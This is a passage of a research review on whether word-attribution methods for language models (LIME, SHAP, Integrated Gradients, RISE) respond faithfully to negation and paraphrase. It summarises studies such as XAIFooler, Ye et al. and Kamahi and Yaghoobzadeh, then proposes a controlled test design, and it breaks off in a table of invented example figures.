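In 2023, Burger and colleagues built XAIFooler, a program that manipulates LIME's explanations. It leaves the highest-ranked words alone and replaces others with synonyms of the same part of speech. It keeps a replacement only if the predicted label stays the same, the meaning stays close according to an embedding measure, and the explanation moves further from the original. It replaces at most 10% of the words, or three in a short text. In one example, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (from "joint pain") from third place to eleventh, while the classifier still predicted peptic ulcers.

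The most useful part of the design is a comparison with LIME's movement on unchanged text. These are the changes in the ranks of the top words for BERT:

| Texts | Unchanged text | Random swaps | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.66 | 6.80 | 11.44 |
| Symptom descriptions | 1.65 | 2.49 | 4.75 |
| Gender-bias sentences | 0.55 | 1.38 | 2.10 |

In film reviews, random swaps moved the ranks only 20% more than LIME's randomness did. Without the first column, a reader could mistake that randomness for a response to the new wording. In the short gender-bias sentences, random swaps moved the ranks 2.5 times as much as LIME's randomness, so the edits clearly had an effect there. XAIFooler's edits moved the ranks at least twice as much as LIME's randomness in all three datasets.

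Burger and colleagues criticize a 2021 attack by Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 copies per explanation and for allowing changes to the top-ranked words, which naturally alters the explanation. Both criticisms also apply to the stability test of Yin and colleagues, which uses similarly few copies for LIME and changes the most important words first.

XAIFooler avoids these problems but can't show that LIME causes the rest of the movement. Among the words it may replace, it starts with those whose removal changes the prediction most. Replacing these words is especially likely to affect the model, so a faithful explanation might have to change too. The edited texts are also less natural. For film reviews, perplexity (a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text) rose from 34.5 to 67.8. Since the program searches for the most damaging swaps, its results show how far explanations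 can move, not how far they would move after an ordinary rewording.

### Rewording more of the text

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They used SHAP to explain BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on SST-2 and IMDB film reviews. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the attributions of texts with the same label. For BERT on SST-2 test sentences, the score fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after the rewording, a statistically significant drop ($p = 0.021$). Across both datasets, it fell by 10–14% for BERT and 9–10% for RoBERTa.

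Sakib and colleagues take this as evidence that paraphrasing makes attributions less stable, but their score compares different texts that share a label, before and after rewording, rather than each text with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews may have almost no words in common, so a similarity of 0.11 does not mean that the attributions are unstable. The drop after rewording suggests that the attributions changed, but it doesn't show by how much. Part of the drop could be an artefact, because cosine similarity compares the lists of scores position by position, and a rare synonym that splits into several tokens would shift all the scores after it.

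SHAP's sampling noise may be large here as well. Sakib and colleagues allowed it 100 evaluations per text, too few to remove each word of an average IMDB review once. They acknowledge that the score includes noise from the explainer but report no figure for repeated runs on unchanged text. They also paired texts mainly by the labels in the dataset, so a paraphrase that changed the model's prediction could still have counted.

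Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, come closer to the setting of the coherency experiment, because they tested GPT-2, on questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They score whole parts of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, instead of single words. Their method, RISE, measures how much a part $C_i$ reveals about the output $\hat{T}$ beyond what the other parts $C_{\setminus i}$ already reveal:

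$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\hat{T} \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(\hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right]$$

It then divides each $\Delta_i$ by their total, so that the scores sum to 1. If a passage appears twice, neither copy gets credit, because removing one copy removes no information from the prompt. Adding a copy can therefore completely change the correct RISE scores without changing the answer.

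Sengupta and colleagues make the same argument about paraphrases. New wording can change how much a passage overlaps with the rest of the prompt, so the ranking may rightly change. Elsewhere in the paper, they contradict this by comparing explanations only when the output is unchanged and counting any change in the attribution as instability. Their first position is more convincing, because the evidence on negation shows that the logits can change a lot even when the top token stays the same.

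Sengupta and colleagues' results do not show how much of the movement was justified. In the main comparison, which used duplicated and paraphrased prompts, the rankings before and after the edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention weights and 0.81 for a method that removes parts of the prompt. They think RISE scored low because it moves credit away from duplicates. But in a separate breakdown of the same measure, RISE scored 0.69 after paraphrasing, 0.74 after duplication and 0.72 after reordering, and they do not explain the difference. Their measure of how much credit is split between duplicates is also inconsistent, at 0.50 in the main comparison and 0.06 to 0.10 in the breakdown.

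In another test, on 30 prompts, RISE and leave-one-out gave exactly the same results. A likely reason is that, for a single prompt and answer, the logarithm inside the brackets is the fall in the answer's log-probability when part $i$ is removed, which is leave-one-out with the log-probability as its target. RISE can differ from leave-one-out only in its averaging and in how it estimates the probabilities. To find out whether the movement of RISE's attributions under paraphrase is genuine, researchers would need evidence that the model had come to depend on different parts of the prompt.

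### Fluent variants instead of broken text

Some of the instability may come from the unnatural text that perturbation methods produce. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may give unpredictable results on such fragments. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps instead. For each random selection of words to keep, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes one fluent version of the sentence, leaving those words unchanged. Half of the 20 versions are meant to preserve the predicted label and half to change it. A linear model then estimates the word scores, as in ordinary LIME.

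The fixed words matter because free paraphrasing changes syntax, vocabulary and tone together, so the linear model can't separate their effects on the prediction. Paraphrase tests of attributions have the same problem. If a whole sentence is reworded and its attribution scores change, the researcher can't tell which part of the rewording was responsible.

Mihaila and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on 150 texts, with 50 each for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability. They measured how well the scores matched the words that people had marked as important. The figures below give the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so 0.5 is what random scores would achieve:

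| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Hate speech (HateXplain) | Acceptability (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three datasets, but LIME's scores on hate speech and acceptability are suspiciously far below 0.5. Noise from broken text should push scores towards 0.5. Reversing LIME's rankings would raise its scores to 0.664 on hate speech and 0.745 on acceptability, ahead of LIME-LLM on both. LIME may have scored so low because it explained a fixed class instead of the predicted one. This would reverse the scores for the acceptability texts, which all came from the "unacceptable" class, and for the hate speech texts, none of which came from the "normal" class. It would also explain a score close to 0.5 on the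 sentiment texts, which were half positive and half negative.

Over 30 random seeds, the 95% confidence intervals for LIME's averages were no wider than ±0.003. This is consistent with the evidence that individual explanations are noisy, because averaging over 50 texts hides most of the variation in each explanation. A coherency score is also an average, so a small spread between seeds would not show that the attributions for individual pairs are reliable.

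The test also measures plausibility, which fluent variants could improve for the wrong reason, since Claude chooses the replacements and its choices may reflect its own sense of which words matter, which probably resembles people's. Mihaila and colleagues did not measure how far LIME-LLM's scores move between runs or under paraphrase. Sentences in SST-2 average 19 tokens and LIME-LLM uses 20 versions of each, so the linear model has about as many unknowns as observations, and its scores could still vary considerably from run to run.

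## Whether attributions track edits that change the meaning

Stability tests don't show whether an attribution should have changed, because they don't compare the scores with the model's behavior. A more direct test is to edit the words that an attribution ranks highly and see whether the prediction changes. In these experiments, attributions usually predict the model's response better than chance, but often only slightly, and some popular methods do no better than random scores. Most of the experiments used question answering or sentiment classification, so they provide only indirect evidence about negation in next-token prediction.

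### Predicting behaviour from a single attribution

People tend to take a highlighted word as a sign that changing it might change the answer. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tested whether this interpretation is reliable, using a RoBERTa model that answers questions about short passages.

One of their questions compares two films that the passage calls documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", as did DiffMask, a method that learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer. A reader would naturally conclude from these scores that the model had compared the two descriptions, but it also answered "yes" to all three passages the researchers made by replacing one or both occurrences with "romance". A third method, which scores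 pairs of tokens, had given most of the credit to links with words in the question and little to "documentary". Its attribution looked less sensible but better predicted how the model would answer the edited passages.

To test this, Ye and colleagues started with a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two properties that the question mentions", and built a small neighbourhood of edited passages by hand. For the question "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?", they described each man as "French" or "German" in the passage, giving four combinations, only one of which makes "yes" correct. They counted the hypothesis as true for that neighbourhood if the model's answer changed for at least one edited passage.

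The attribution had to predict this outcome from the original passage alone. For methods that score words, the researchers added up the scores of the property words $P$ ("French" and "German" here). For methods that score pairs, they added up every pair with at least one member in $P$:

$$f_{\text{word}}=\sum_{i\in P}s_i,\qquad f_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{i\in P\,\lor\,j\in P}s_{ij}$$

If the total exceeded some threshold, the researchers counted it as a prediction that the answer would change. They made 50 such sets, 200 passages in all, and the answer changed in 52% of them.

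A word can influence a model even if replacing it leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing "documentary" may have lowered the probability of "yes" while leaving it above that of "no", just as a negation often shifts a model's logits without changing its top token. Ye and colleagues chose a two-way label because the words seemed either to matter for the answer or not to matter at all. But this test would count an attribution as wrong if it correctly credited "documentary" with raising the probability of "yes".

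### How much the attributions predicted

The table gives each method's accuracy, then its AUC, both in per cent. AUC is the chance that the totals rank two sets with different outcomes correctly, so guessing would score 50. The last two columns come from two further tests with other kinds of edit.

| Method | Unit it scores | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Adversarial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
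| Always the commoner outcome | – | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's own confidence | – | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | Words | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | Words | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Words | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| DiffMask | Words | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
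| Attention attribution | Pairs | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

The accuracies are too high, because Ye and colleagues gave each method the threshold that worked best on the same sets they were scoring. On the yes/no questions, the confidence baseline had an AUC of 49.8, no better than chance, yet with its best threshold it was right about 32 of the 50 sets. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were right about 36. Their AUCs of 70 to 75 are better evidence, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. With 50 sets, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 7 points, so the word scores probably contained some information about the model's behaviour, but the test is too small to rank the three methods.

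The layer-wise method, which Ye and colleagues designed themselves, was right about 42 sets, and its lead over every other method on these questions was statistically significant. It applies Integrated Gradients to the attention between tokens instead of to their embeddings. For layer $l$, the scores are

$$A_l\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_l(D,\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\,d\alpha$$

where $A_l$ holds the layer's attention weights, $D$ is the input, and $F_l$ is the model's output when $\alpha$ scales the weights in that layer only. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two tables of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. Adding up the results over all heads and layers gives one score for each pair of tokens. Plain attention attribution scales every layer at once, which may distort the gradients because later attention weights depend on earlier ones.

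Ye and colleagues conclude that scores for pairs suit reading comprehension better than scores for words, which is plausible for questions about whether two things match. But the advantage of pairs in this test comes from a single method. Archipelago and plain attention attribution also score pairs, and on the yes/no questions both did worse than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which score words.

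### Edits that expose a shortcut

Bridge questions take two steps to answer. One asks for the seating capacity of the home arena of an ice hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, so the model should first find out which arena that was. A model that takes a shortcut looks for the capacity of any arena, and an extra sentence about a stadium in Munich may mislead it. Ye and colleagues wrote two such sentences for each of 50 questions, and the model changed its answer to 56% of the questions. They used the share of the question's total attribution score that fell on its main part (here, roughly, how many people an arena can seat) to predict which answers would change. The layer-wise method predicted one more question correctly than SHAP did.

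The test with adversarial sentences used 276 questions from an existing dataset of misleading additions. The predictions were based on the scores of names and numbers in the question, on the theory that a model that uses them should be harder to mislead. LIME's predictions were right for 67.7% of the questions, compared with 70.0% for the layer-wise method and 58.3% for the model's confidence. This test had the larger sample, so it is firmer evidence that word scores can help predict behaviour.

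In both of these tests, the added sentence does not change the correct answer. They are useful for measuring how well attributions reveal a shortcut, but only the yes/no test changes the correct answer, as negation does.

Ye and colleagues also reordered the paragraphs of a passage. This often changed the prediction, probably because the model had learned that answers tend to come early. The attribution methods they tested can't show an effect of position. Inserting "not" also moves every later word by one place, so these methods could miss part of a model's response to a negation for the same reason.

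### Scores for phrases

The idea of scoring combinations of words is older than this experiment, and negation was one of the reasons for it, since the reversal in "not good" belongs to both words jointly. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running state. For a chosen phrase, the method splits the state after each word into two parts:

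$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything that involves other words. Passing the final $\beta_t$ through the model's output layer gives a score for the phrase.

Murdoch and colleagues measured the effect of a negation by taking the score of the whole phrase and subtracting the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates. They did this for phrases from film reviews, some positive overall ("isn't a bad film") and some negative ("isn't very interesting"). These interaction scores clearly differed between the two groups, while leave-one-out scores overlapped around zero. The result appears only in a chart. The grouping relies on people's ratings of the phrases, so the result doesn't establish that the LSTM itself read each phrase correctly.

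Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, pointed out that the score of a phrase in contextual decomposition still depends on the rest of the sentence. One of their two alternatives, sampling and occlusion, replaces the neighbouring words with others drawn from a language model, blanks out the phrase, and averages the effect:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal S}\bigl[s(p,c)-s(\varnothing,c)\bigr]$$

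The set $\mathcal S$ contains the sampled contexts, $s(p,c)$ is the model's output for phrase $p$ in context $c$, and $\varnothing$ marks the blank. Scoring longer and longer phrases this way gives a hierarchy of scores, in which "interesting" can be positive and "not interesting" negative. The phrases that the methods extracted from a sentiment model as signs of a bad review included "neither funny nor provocative".

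For BERT, the phrase scores from sampling and occlusion correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings, compared with 0.31 for contextual decomposition. These correlations measure how plausible the scores are to people. A more telling experiment used an LSTM that Jin and colleagues had trained to mislabel single words without changing its accuracy on whole sentences. Feeding each word to this LSTM on its own gave scores that correlated at −0.38 with the weights of a word-counting model, compared with 0.68 for a normal LSTM. The scores from sampling and occlusion still correlated with those weights at above 0.60. A model's response to a fragment can therefore be a poor guide to how it uses those words in a sentence.

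The coherency test would probably be unfair to these methods. The score of "good" is meant to be independent of its context, so it should be about the same with and without "not", even when the prediction reverses. The reversal appears in the score for "not good", which a comparison of the shared words leaves out.

### Rewriting the important words

Ye and colleagues edited their passages by hand, which limits the size of the test. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained language models to do the editing. Each training example contains a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens hidden, its label, and the original text, so the editor learns to fill the gaps to fit the label.

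In this test, a predictor model labels a text, for example as a positive film review, and an attribution method ranks the tokens. The researchers hide the top 10% and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the predictor's second-ranked label. If the predictor still gives its original label, they hide the top 20%, and so on up to half of the text. A faithful method should rank the words that mattered to the predictor highest, so the editor should change the label more often and with fewer edits.

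The predictor was Gemma 2B, which gives its label as the next token, so the setting is closer to the coherency experiment than the question-answering tests are. The researchers used one version fine-tuned on each dataset and one ordinary instruction-tuned version. They made the attributions contrastive by subtracting each token's score for the runner-up label from its score for the chosen label.

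Using an editor also avoids the unnatural text that deletion and masking produce. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable the predictor found each altered text, and counted it as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the unedited ones. These are the ranges over six attribution methods, for sentences from film reviews:

| What happens to the highly ranked tokens | Abnormal for fine-tuned Gemma | Abnormal for instruction-tuned Gemma |
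|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Replacement with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Replacement with an "unknown" token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Attention on them set to zero | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned model may partly mean that fine-tuning had made it less sensitive to whether text looks normal. But the damage does seem to matter less for that model, because the attribution methods ranked much the same however the researchers replaced the tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the different editors agreed well.

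The last row is relevant to the coherency experiment, in which Amara and colleagues hid words from Mistral by setting the attention on them to zero. Mistral wasn't fine-tuned for the task either, so many of its inputs may have been abnormal too. This could help explain why four standard methods did no better than random scores on Mistral, but not why two of them worked well on GPT-2.

### How often the prediction flipped

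Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report the share of 200 texts per dataset in which the editor managed to change the label. These are averages over their three editors, for film reviews (SST-2) and for news stories sorted into four topics (AG-News):

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 67.8% | 33.0% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
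| Leave-one-out | 53.5% | 29.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient × input | 32.0% | 26.7% | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 20.7% | 25.2% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 19.8% | 23.7% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Random scores | 21.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 18.8% |

On film reviews, rewriting the words with the largest gradients changed the fine-tuned model's label three times as often as rewriting random words. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores on these reviews. For the instruction-tuned model, the best methods beat random scores by only about 12 points. On news stories, hardly any method did better than random.

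Integrated Gradients may have done poorly because of its settings, since the researchers averaged over only five steps, and Nguyen found a large error in another model even with 200. Gradient size may have done well because it measures how fast the output would change if the word changed, which is nearly what this test measures, rather than how much the word contributed. In "I saw this film twice and loved it", an editor could replace "film" with "terrible film", and the label might flip even though "film" had contributed nothing to it. Editors can often do this, since rewriting random words in the baseline changed about a fifth of the labels on film reviews.

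The researchers' other measure, the average share of tokens they had to hide, usually agrees with the flip rate. One exception was on longer film reviews, with the instruction-tuned model and the largest editor. Random scores led to a flip in 55.5% of texts, compared with 44.0% for gradient size, but gradient size required hiding a slightly smaller share of tokens on average because its flips came earlier. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit quirks of the predictor. They tested only classification.

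### Tracking an edit and surviving a comparison

These designs can give a poor score to an explainer that would do well on a coherency test, such as the earlier one that returns one random ranking for each predicted token. In the yes/no test, its scores for the property words would be unrelated to whether those words mattered, so its AUC would be around 50. In the test with editors, its scores would flip as many labels as random scores do. The designs check whether the highly ranked words are the ones that affect the prediction, whereas pairwise similarity measures only whether the ranking has changed.

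A fixed list of emotional words, with "loved" and "terrible" near the top, contains no information about the particular model, but it would probably do well in the test with editors on film reviews. Like any fixed ranking, it would get a coherency score of about zero. It would also do badly in the yes/no test, because property words that look equally important to a person matter in some sets and not in others.

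The closest equivalent of the yes/no test for negation would use the score of "not" to predict whether removing the word changes the top token. The 267 pairs in the Mistral experiment would already be enough to try this.

### Tests on newer models

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests word-level attributions of a current large model on negated minimal pairs. The closest is Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which uses GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and scores internal features instead of words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one time. Researchers hope to match these features to single concepts. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to recognize sentiment from the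 features and used SHAP to explain the classifier.

They then made 100 minimal pairs, either by adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentence's only emotional word. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the right direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. SHAP's scores distinguished the features whose activity had changed from the others fairly well for additions, with an AUC of 0.792, but were close to chance for deletions, with an AUC of 0.520.

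Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. A simpler explanation may be that the scores came from the edited sentence, where the deleted word's features would mostly be inactive, so SHAP would assign them little credit. In that case, a test on negation would work better if it scored "not" in the prompt that contains it.

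The good result for additions is also weaker than it looks. Scores computed for the sentence itself reached an AUC of 0.792, but so did a single set of scores averaged over thousands of other sentences and used for every pair. So SHAP may have identified features that matter for sentiment in general, without tracking the particular edit. The sentence's own scores did correlate somewhat better with the measured effect of switching features off (0.54, compared with 0.46 for the averaged scores).

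In the main experiment, which covered 116 features, SHAP's scores for a non-linear classifier had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of each feature's effect on GPT-2 and no significant correlation with its direction. Direction is what a negation reverses. The attribution methods also agreed with one another far more closely than with the measured effects, so agreement between two methods is not good evidence that either is faithful. (The classifier being explained is not GPT-2 itself, which may account for some of the mismatch.)

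The lack of tests on larger models is understandable. Sarpong and Commey note that the output is a whole sequence, that the units to score could be anything from word fragments to documents, and that gradient methods with many steps take a great deal of computation on the largest models. Much of the newer work instead tests explanations in ordinary language. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that a model without special training said a passage had influenced its answer in 98% of cases where it had, but also in 65% of cases where it hadn't. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help other models predict what the Qwen models would do on altered inputs.

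*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the design closest to that of Ye and colleagues. It puts attributions into words and measures how much they help a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Among the attribution formats, pointing to whole sentences helped most, but sentence-level attributions can't isolate the effect of a single word like "not".

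## How to build a test that tells sensitivity from noise

When negating a prompt changes an attribution, the change is evidence of sensitivity only if it is larger than the changes that harmless edits cause, and only if the attribution explains the same thing in both prompts. The Mistral experiment did not show that either condition was met. Most of the difficulties that Amara and colleagues describe in their position paper have workable remedies, which researchers could combine in one test.

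### One question for both prompts

In the Mistral experiment, each attribution explained whichever token the model ranked first after that particular prompt. When the top token changed, the question changed with it. An invented model shows how misleading this can be. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it computes the logits of "frog" and "dog" by adding up these amounts, and ignores the other words:

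| Word | Adds to "frog" | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| amphibian | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| not | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Without "not", the logits are 5 for "frog" and 3 for "dog", so the model predicts "frog", and "amphibian" (4) ranks above "animal" (1). With "not", the logits are 2 for "frog" and 3 for "dog", so the model predicts "dog", and "animal" (3) ranks above "amphibian" (0). The two shared words have swapped ranks even though their contributions to each logit are unchanged, and the coherency score would count the swap in the method's favour.

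The remedy is to explain the same contrast in both prompts, such as the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog", which Zhou and colleagues used to measure whether models respond to negation. "Animal" then scores 2 and "amphibian" scores −4 in both prompts. "Not" scores 3, which accounts for the whole change in the contrast from −2 to 1.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining why a language model predicts one token, the target, instead of another, the foil. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh write the contrastive score as the score for the target minus the score for the foil. This works for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, but not for methods that use the size of the gradient, because subtracting the sizes of two gradients does not give the size of their difference. Those methods have to take the gradient of the difference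 between the model's outputs for the two tokens, then measure its size.

According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which explains wrong answers in this way, a contrast removes the computation that both tokens share. So if "animal" raised "frog" and "dog" equally, it would score zero, even though it may be why the model names an animal at all.

A contrast also makes it unnecessary to choose between logits and log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and this term cancels:

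$$\log P(y_-) - \log P(y_+) = \ell(y_-) - \ell(y_+)$$

The term does not cancel for a single token, which Nguyen gives as the reason logits and log-probabilities ranked the prompt tokens differently.

Nguyen's experiments suggest that changing the question has a large effect on attributions. Even when the token being explained stayed the same, changing the scale of the target or preventing the model's own generated tokens from receiving credit left only 43–60% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens in place. Replacing "frog" with "dog" changes the question more, so it probably disturbs attributions at least as much.

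Nguyen recommends stating an Attribution Contract with every attribution. The contract has five items: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the parts of the input that can receive credit. In a coherency test, all five should be the same for both prompts.

Researchers should choose the two answers to compare before running the model, and preferably choose several pairs, because Mistral's accuracy on negated prompts depended on which answers Zhou and colleagues compared. They should not use the top token for each prompt, since the two are often the same. Amara and colleagues add that some next tokens, such as function words, are hardly worth explaining because they depend little on the preceding words. "A mom is not a" has no obvious pair of answers, so the test would need different sentences from those in the Mistral experiment.

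### Replacing a word instead of inserting one

Inserting "not" shifts the position of every later word. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by comparing "not" with "indeed". Both words are adverbs in the same position, so the swap probably also leaves the grammatical tree unchanged. This matters for SyntaxShap because adding a word to a level of the tree changes the coalitions it uses. If a word splits into several tokens, Amara and colleagues suggest averaging the tokens' scores or, for Shapley values, treating the tokens as a single player.

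The swap also means that researchers no longer have to discard the negation word to get lists of equal length. They can match the score of "not" with the score of "indeed" and compare all the words. They should still report the edited word separately from the rest, as the position paper proposes, because the two parts can behave very differently. If a method's scores add up to the target, and the target is the same for both prompts when all the words are hidden, then

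$$\Delta(P_-) - \Delta(P_+) = \bigl(\phi_{\text{not}} - \phi_{\text{indeed}}\bigr) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} \bigl(\phi_i^- - \phi_i^+\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the contrast, $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the two prompts, and $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$ are the scores of a shared word $i$ in each. In the invented model, the edited word accounts for the whole change and the shared words for none of it. A test that drops the edited word would find no response there, although the attribution is exactly right.

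Leave-one-out and SyntaxShap don't satisfy this equation, and Integrated Gradients often satisfies it poorly. A gap between the two sides is a reason for caution but doesn't make a method useless. When Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients by removing or restoring the top-ranked words, the size of the gap correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far the method's rankings beat random ones.

### Four comparisons for every sentence

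Amara and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph to separate an edit's direct and indirect effects on the attribution. Control edits that change the form of the text but not its meaning also help to separate them. For the prompt "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", the test would make four comparisons:

| Comparison | Second prompt | What can change the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | The same prompt with another random seed | Sampling noise |
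| Neutral edit | "An animal that is truly an amphibian is a" | Noise and one new word |
| Paraphrase | "A creature that is indeed an amphibian is a" | Noise and more new wording |
| Negation | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | Noise, one new word, and the model's response to the new meaning |

Repeating the run on the original prompt gives the noise floor, which is how much the attributions vary when the prompt stays the same. Researchers should repeat the negated prompt too, because sampled attributions are probably noisier where words interact strongly. If a company hosts the model, the output being explained may also vary between runs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can explain closed ones, reports that hosted models' outputs did not fully match across repeated runs.

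A method with no random step gives the same result each time it runs on the same prompt, but its error can still differ between prompts. In OLMoE, Nguyen traced much of the error in Integrated Gradients to the model switching between sub-networks along the path from the baseline. Keeping the original sub-networks reduced the median gap from 47% to 17%. A new word could change this error regardless of its meaning, and only the neutral edit would reveal the change.

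The neutral edit is the most important control because it matches the negation in size. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) makes the same argument about classifications. If a change of framing alters 10% of a model's labels, any other change of words might have altered just as many. Its neutral swaps include "said" for "stated" and "Monday" for "Tuesday". The second swap changes the meaning but shouldn't affect the label, so whether an edit is neutral depends on the output being tested.

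A control that uses "truly" can't rule out that the model is reacting to the mere presence of "not". To test for that, researchers need a negation that doesn't change the relevant statement. *ScoNe* (2023) provides a model for such edits in 1,202 sets of six examples, where each negation may or may not affect the correct answer. In one example, a cowboy "did not fall off a horse", and a second "not" applies only to how important the competition was, so it doesn't affect whether he fell. Here, researchers could compare a prompt that begins "Whether or not it is large" with one that begins "Even if it is very large".

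Paraphrases test how well the method handles larger changes in wording. Some should keep the negation but change its form. The position paper's example is the pair "After dinner, they are not hungry" and "After dinner, none of them is hungry", in which "not" and "none" should be equally important.

### Checking the control edits

Edits that are supposed to preserve meaning need checking. *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for rewording prompts, uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same and edit distance to measure how much of the text has changed. Without edit distance, a judge could score well by approving nearly identical sentences. The median edit distance ranged from 0.13 for single-character changes to 0.52 for rewrites by a model.

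*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses stricter rules to test AI judges on scientific sentences. Its control edits may change only the surface form and must keep the length within a set percentage. A model from a different family then checks the facts, the claim's scope and the formality, and the test excludes any pair that fails a check. Similar rules would work for negation, but people should check at least a sample, since language models are unreliable about negation.

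*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) shows how unmatched controls can make a result hard to interpret. Eliasof studied how models choose between answer options. He measured how strongly the internal activity at each pair of tokens varies together, and used this to measure how closely the model relates the options to one another. Edits that changed the meaning affected the late layers more than superficial control edits did, but rewrites that preserved the meaning also had large effects, sometimes larger than the meaning-changing edits had. Eliasof concludes that this comparison doesn't isolate meaning, because the edits changed content and wording together. He measured internal geometry, not attributions, so the result only suggests that attributions might have the same problem.

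A second experiment matched the number of tokens exactly. One prompt read "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" Eliasof either changed "left of" to "right of", which reverses the answer, or renamed the people Clara and David. Reversing the relation affected late layers more than renaming the people did in both models he tested, Pythia-2.8B (30 pairs) and Qwen2.5-7B (20 pairs).

This is better evidence, but Eliasof's measure compares the correct option with the wrong one, and the reversal swaps the two. The measure would therefore change sign even if the model's activity stayed the same, and Eliasof acknowledges that the effect includes this swap. Explaining "frog" in one prompt and "dog" in the other has the same problem, and the solution is also the same. Here, it means measuring Alice against Bob in both prompts.

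### The same similarity with opposite verdicts

Suppose that three attribution methods have the same average similarity of 0.60 between affirmative and negated prompts. All the numbers here are invented. The similarities are correlations between the scores of all the words, including the edited one:

| Comparison | Change in the contrast | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
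| Neutral edit | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
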